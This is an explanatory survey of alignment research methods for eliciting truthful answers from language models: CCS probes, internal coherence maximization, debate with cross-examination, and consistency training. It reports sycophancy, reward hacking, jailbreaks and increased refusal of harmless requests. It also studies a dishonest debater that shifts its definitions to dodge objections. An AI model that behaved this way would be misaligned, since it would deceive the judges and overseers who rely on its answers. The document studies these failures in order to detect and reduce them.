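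Each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, becomes two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The model processes the two separately, so the activations for one can't reflect the other. The obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "no" text is true. Fitting adjusts the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

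L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that without distinguishing anything, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Fitting the probe uses no correct answers and doesn't change the model's weights. It also doesn't establish which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe under both interpretations and reported the higher accuracy.

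Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same model, the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could therefore detect something that the misleading text had not changed, at least in these small models from 2022 or earlier.

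The loss forces p⁺ and p⁻ to sum to 1 on the questions used for fitting, so that result means little there. If they also sum to 1 on new questions, this suggests that the activations contain a feature, not necessarily truth, that reverses between a statement and its negation. The model can't have produced this pattern by copying, because the statement and its negation are in separate texts.

Suppose every prompt mentions the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe that detects whether Alice would agree with a text gives p⁺ near 1 and p⁻ near 0 when her answer is yes, and the reverse when it is no. Its loss is as low as that of a probe for truth. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 questions into two groups, and any that the probe can read from the activations gives a loss as low as the correct one does.

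*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) demonstrates this failure with prompts that describe a character's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why it happens. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. The paper proposes sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately.

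In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several related methods on Llama 3.1. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods became more than ten percentage points less accurate. Extra punctuation in one solution reduced accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method still sorted the statements by political leaning.

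Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious computer commands using training examples that were at least 99% safe, as real data might be. No method that learned from those examples reached an AUROC above 0.75. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### Internal coherence maximization

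CCS compares a statement only with its own negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compares every label in a dataset with all the others. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels each claim true or false, then trains the model on these labels.

To score a set of labels D, a program takes each claim xᵢ in turn, puts the other claims and their labels in the context, and reads the probability that the model gives to the claim's own label yᵢ. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

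P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

It then subtracts I(D), the number of logical conflicts among the labels:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The weight α, which Wen and colleagues initially set to 50, balances the two parts. Two different answers to the same sum would conflict if both were labelled "true", and so would "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The penalty is there mainly because a set with the same label on every claim can be very predictable. When Wen and colleagues removed the conflict rule, the search for the more helpful of two replies almost always ended with every claim labelled the same.

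Comparing every possible labelling would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, usually eight, and repairs any conflicts.
2. It picks another claim, favoring those with a logical connection to claims it has already labelled.
3. It puts the labelled claims in the context and gives the new one the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If two labels conflict, it tries the combinations that don't and chooses the one with the highest U.
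5. If U has risen, it keeps the change. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where T gets smaller as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape a poor early labelling by temporarily accepting a worse score. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

In the main tests, Wen and colleagues used pretrained Llama models with 8 billion weights for maths and 70 billion for the other tasks:

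| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for the first two tasks were the benchmark's correct answers. For the third task, each label came from a single human annotator, and ICM did better than training on those labels. ICM also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

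All the labels share contexts, so a high score is evidence of within-context coherence. It doesn't show that the model would give the same labels to the same claims in fresh contexts. When Wen and colleagues asked about each claim without any labelled examples, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The shared context therefore seems to have helped the models a great deal, but it also allows mistaken labels to support each other.

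An invented example shows how a wrong labelling can win. Suppose a dataset has 100 claims, ten of them popular misconceptions. With the correct labels in the context, the model gives probability 0.9 to each correct label on the ordinary claims, but only 0.5 on the misconceptions. The total is

90 × ln 0.9 + 10 × ln 0.5 = −16.4

Labels that record what most people believe follow a more familiar pattern, and the model might give each of them 0.95:

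100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1

If neither set contains a logical conflict, the second has the higher U, even though ten of its labels are wrong. Llama did not seem to make this mistake on the misconceptions in the table, but later tests showed that the conflict rule for that task was unusually helpful.

Wen and colleagues showed another limit of ICM using pairs of poems. They labeled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun. They conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts already prominent in the model. In one comparison, ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, perhaps because ICM's labels were closer to the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes probably fit that understanding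 too, which would make them hard to detect by looking for conflicts.

A dataset can have several coherent labellings. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to produce examples that steer a model toward the values of a particular group. This is useful for representing that group, but it also shows that coherence alone does not pick out one correct viewpoint.

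*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect coherence to help anyway. When there are few correct labels, many rules fit them equally well, and preferring the behavior to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability is a good way to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. This reasoning depends on the assumption that the pretrained model is the best available starting guess, so the preference gives little protection against falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability.

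### Later tests of ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues studied in 2026 which parts of ICM produced its results. They found that a few examples with random labels, which show a model little more than a task's format and subject, closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correct ones. A simple alternative, which used the model's answers from one round as examples for the next and corrected any that conflicted, closed 83 to 100%. Part of ICM's success therefore came from how easy it was to get these models to do the tasks at all.

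They also found that the conflict rule for the misconceptions task gave away information about the correct answers. It required all the false answers to a question to share one label and all the true answers to share the other, and nobody could have written such a rule without the answer key. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that doesn't host a national government. The program could only mark all four as true or all four as false, so if the model was sure about one, it got the others right too.

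Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce two of the results with the published code and settings. On the comparison of replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. A user without the correct answers would not have known to stop at 75%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

The benefits may also depend on the dataset being small. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while their simple label-free methods mostly failed to improve or fell to near chance. They did not test ICM itself at this size. ICM takes a lot of computation because each new label requires recalculating the probabilities of the existing ones, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples.

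### Debate with cross-examination

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for and against an answer, after which a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still recognize a flaw once an opponent pointed it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes an interactive version in which each statement joins a transcript that every player can see for the rest of the debate.

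With a single transcript, a dishonest debater can wait for an objection before deciding what its earlier words meant. Suppose it claims there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent disputes the second group, the debater can say it counted 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater can say the second range starts after 5. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other, and a debate that follows one objection at a time may never bring out both replies. This is a deliberate version of the masking described in "How agreement inside a conversation hides contradictions between conversations".

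In this example, the opponent could ask for a definition at the start, but a long technical argument has too many ambiguous terms for that. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles, including one about a floating block of ice with an air bubble inside. Dishonest debaters could let "the iceberg" include the air in one step and exclude it in another. In response, the researchers let a debater question copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. People can't be copied, so the researchers had to imitate this with special rules, but it is easy to run a language model again on the first part of a transcript.

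The copy has not seen the later objection, so it can't choose the definition that best answers that objection. If the copy says "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the opponent attacks the addition. If it says the range excludes 5, the opponent attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Suppose the dishonest debater has not settled on a definition and each copy picks one of two at random. Five copies will all agree only about 6% of the time. But five copies of an honest debater that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will also disagree about 23% of the time. A judge therefore can't treat a single conflicting answer as proof of dishonesty and has to look at how often each answer comes up.

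The copies share the model's weights and everything in the transcript before the split. If either leads one copy to give a false account, every other copy may repeat it. The opponent then knows exactly what the account is but still has to find the false step. A dishonest debater can exploit this by giving an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw. The copies might also all refuse to commit to an answer, or always answer "yes". Asking some of them the opposite question would expose the second tactic.

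In theory, with ideal players and a judge who can do only limited work, ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which contains all of PSPACE as well as problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers and find flaws in enormous computations, which real models may not be able to do.

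Some formal work uses the term differently. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a model in which one debater states the probability of each next step in a computation, and the other, the cross-examiner, either accepts that probability or stops the debate to dispute it. The judge then checks only the disputed probability, using an outside source of answers. The protection comes from checking one step, not from comparing what separate copies of a debater would say.

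Experiments with language models have had mixed results even for ordinary debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), stronger models argued about code and logic problems in front of weaker judges. Debate helped in three of the five pairings, when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit, so longer exchanges in a shared transcript added little on these tasks. The result doesn't settle whether cross-examination would help, because a critique of an answer doesn't show how another copy of the debater would have explained that answer.

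### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that it responds the same way with and without text that should not matter. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason about multiple-choice questions and answer them. They then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The two responses come from separate contexts, so after training the model has to resist the suggestion without seeing what it would have answered otherwise.

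They tested the model on new questions, with the kind of suggestion used in training and eight other influences. Most figures measure how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored that answer. The figures for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options measure how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without any suggestions in the prompts.

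| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| A wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% |

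The training clearly reduced the effect of some influences that it did not include. It hardly reduced the effect of a bad argument, though, and it reduced the effect of option order no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no biasing text the model could learn to ignore. The average effect of the untrained influences fell by 37% when the suggestion in training came in many wordings, but by only 20% when it always had the same wording.

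In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models. They also tried a version that matches the model's activations instead of its words. The two versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, about equally well. Matching words worked much better against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal. On one test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

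For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues included only harmful requests that the model refused in their plain form. They point out that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. If the model complied with a plain request, training it to match that response would teach it to comply with the disguised version too. Someone therefore has to judge which responses the model should learn to match, even if nobody has to write new ones.

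Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, investigated this risk with 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They tried seven methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. Training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It also usually reduced broad misbehavior that had developed from narrow training, such as on risky financial advice. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. The models in the sycophancy test had learned to confirm users' correct sums and went on to confirm incorrect ones.

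Some of the seven methods sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score, for example the one in which the model is most confident. If a model gives a sycophantic answer 40% of the time and that answer always scores highest, choosing the best of three will select it

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

of the time. Africa and Mani prove that such selection increases misbehavior when higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. In their experiments, however, selection was not the main cause of most changes. Training on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the improvement in reward hacking and broad misbehavior, while selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

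### Whether the training generalizes

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem at a time and tested it on others. Training on jailbreaks cut sycophancy by 58%, but the jailbreak success rate in the same comparison barely changed, from 49% to 51%. Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection worked well but raised the jailbreak success rate to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

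Another of their tests put facts about a historical figure before a question, which can lead a model to answer as that person. Training with facts about Hitler stopped the model from taking on his identity, and this generalized to 43 other figures. But none of the methods worked when the same facts came after the question.

Training on paraphrases also makes a model's answers more consistent across rewordings of a question. In *RoParQ* (2025), it made small models about as consistent as much larger ones, or more so. *Position* (2026) argues for optimizing such consistency more widely, including when irrelevant details about the user change. None of these changes affects the correct answer, so a model can learn to ignore them without learning how the answers to different questions should fit together.

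If irrelevant text and rewording never change how often the 60/60 model from earlier sections says yes, consistency training has nothing to correct, even though the model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to more than 1. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model trained only to answer paraphrases alike learned to say "yes" to every question about a medical image, whatever the image contained. Such a model gives every paraphrase the same answer but would say "yes" to both a finding and its negation. Adding a reward for correct answers prevented this, but the method then needed labels.

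The experiments on biasing text measured resistance to influences and attacks, and did not check whether answers to logically related questions agreed. They are good evidence that training can strengthen across-context coherence for the trained variations and some similar ones, but not that it does so in general. To train for coherence between a claim and its negation, developers would have to ask about each in a separate context and penalize credences that don't sum to 1. The first term of the CCS loss does this for a probe, and ArbitrageForecaster does something similar for finished forecasts (see "Checking a model with separate queries").

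| Method | Contexts | Form of coherence relied on | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Separate for a statement and its negation | Across-context, in activations | The probe finds a feature other than truth |
| Internal coherence maximization | Shared by all the labels | Within-context | A coherent but wrong labelling scores highest |
| Debate with one transcript | Shared | Within-context | A debater changes what its words mean to meet each objection |
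| Debate with cross-examination | Shared up to the split, then separate | Across-context | All copies repeat a false account whose flaw the opponent can't find |
| Consistency training | Separate, with and without the biasing text | Across-context, for the trained variations | Bad answers spread, or other variations still change the answer |
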